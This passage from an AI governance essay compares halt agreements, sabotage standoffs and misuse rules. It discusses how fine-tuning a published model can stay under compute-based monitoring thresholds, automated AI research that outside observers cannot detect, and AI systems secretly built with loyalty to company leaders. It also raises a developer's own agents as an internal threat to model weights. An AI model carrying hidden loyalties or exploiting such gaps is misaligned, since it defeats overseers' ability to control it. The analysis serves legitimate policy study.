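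Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. This would clearly violate the agreement that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, but punishing the company wouldn't retrieve the copies. Somebody would have to test the model and stop the company before publication.

The halt agreement's training limits depend on how much compute the company used, not on what the model knows about viruses. For a run above 10²² operations, the technical body could examine the model and pause the training if it found something alarming. But a company could stay far below that figure by starting with a large published model and training it a little further. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for every token of text. Training a model with 100 billion weights on a billion tokens of specialist text would therefore take

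6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations

which is 6% of the level at which monitoring begins. The draft also encourages AI for narrow purposes such as drug discovery, and some of those systems could have dangerous biological skills.

In the last case, a licensed company with excellent security sets thousands of copies of its best model to work on designing the next one. Regulators in a misuse regime would find nothing wrong, because the company bought its chips legally, nobody has stolen the weights, and there are no outside customers to check. Under MAIM, a rival government might sabotage the work if it knew about it. But from the outside, the data centre might look just like one answering customers' questions, so the rival would need a spy or an inspector inside.

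The halt agreement would ban the research and any large training run that came out of it, but the training run would be easier to catch. Much of the research would consist of running an existing model, and no one could tell from a power meter whether the model was fixing a customer's software or inventing a better training method. Auditors might be able to tell from the company's records, if the company showed them everything.

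### Where the regimes conflict

A government worried about both dangers can't simply adopt both sets of rules, because some of them conflict. The tight security that protects model weights from thieves also makes it harder for rival countries to see what a developer is doing. According to Barnett and Scher, a sabotage standoff needs security strong enough to stop terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and interfere. A company would find it hard to aim for that level, since a criminal gang might find or buy the same access a foreign spy uses.

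Inviting inspectors would be safer than tolerating spies. The draft agreement would let inspectors see training code and data under supervision but not take any data away. The developer would still be showing its most valuable methods to a rival country, and Scher and colleagues accept that secrets might leak. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that could read everything on site and report only whether the developer was keeping the rules. They call this speculative, and both countries would have to trust the AI. A simpler compromise would be to have inspectors mostly count chips and estimate how much training the chips had done, which reveals much less than reading the code.

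Reducing the number of developers makes leaks less likely but concentrates power. If each of ten developers had an independent 5% chance of a serious leak every year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% a year. With two developers it would be just under 10%, and inspectors would have fewer places to visit. But those two developers, and the governments that supervised them, would have far more power, which they might misuse themselves.

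*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines how AI could help people seize power. People who want to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI systems could replace many of those people. A head of state might make the systems loyal to him personally, or a company's leaders might secretly build in a loyalty to themselves before selling the systems to the army. Customer checks wouldn't prevent this kind of misuse, because the culprits would be the people in charge of the checks.

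Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a single national project to dominate AI and would prefer several responsible states to have advanced systems. A halt would prevent anyone from having a superintelligence, but the draft would give two governments a veto over most of the world's serious AI work. That veto is one reason to take Barnett and Scher's "medium" rating for lock-in seriously. Under either plan, courts, legislatures and outside evaluators would need a way to find out how the trusted developers were using their own models.

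Export controls create a different conflict. Denying chips to China may slow its developers, but it may also convince Chinese leaders that the United States cares more about winning than about safety. It may also lead them to invest more in Chinese chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to track. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a Chinese invasion would hurt Western AI much more than China's. China would lose even less by invading if it depended less on Taiwanese chips.

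The draft agreement also denies chips to some countries, but any of them could get chips by joining and accepting inspections. Current American controls don't offer China that bargain. The controls make sense if the aim is to stay ahead of China whatever it promises, but a government that wanted a halt would gain more by offering chips in exchange for inspections.

### Measures that serve both

Some measures, such as tracking advanced chips, would be useful whichever danger is greater. Tracking would help officials catch smugglers and would also be necessary for any halt. Governments would do well to start early because, as Scher and colleagues point out, recording only new chips would leave the existing ones unaccounted for, and those would be just as dangerous even if newer chips outnumbered them. A register of large clusters would be fairly cheap and would mostly help against loss of control.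 Extending it to every small purchase would do more to prevent misuse but would burden ordinary buyers much more.

Protecting model weights also helps prevent both misuse and loss of control, but a company worried about loss of control has to guard against its own models as well as thieves. An AI agent working on the company's computers may already have some of the access an outside thief would need.

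Independent testing is useful against both misuse and loss of control, but it has to start earlier for loss of control. If misuse were the only concern, testers could wait until just before public release. To reduce the risk of loss of control, they would have to start during training, before the company connected the model to its internal systems and began using it.

Incident reports help address both misuse and loss of control if they cover what customers attempt and what a developer's own agents do in private tests. They also have to reach someone who can act on them quickly, unlike OpenAI's message to Australia about the Medicare break-in. A report that explained which safeguard failed would let other developers check for the same weakness. Legal protection for whistleblowers would also help, because employees sometimes know about incidents their company has decided not to report.
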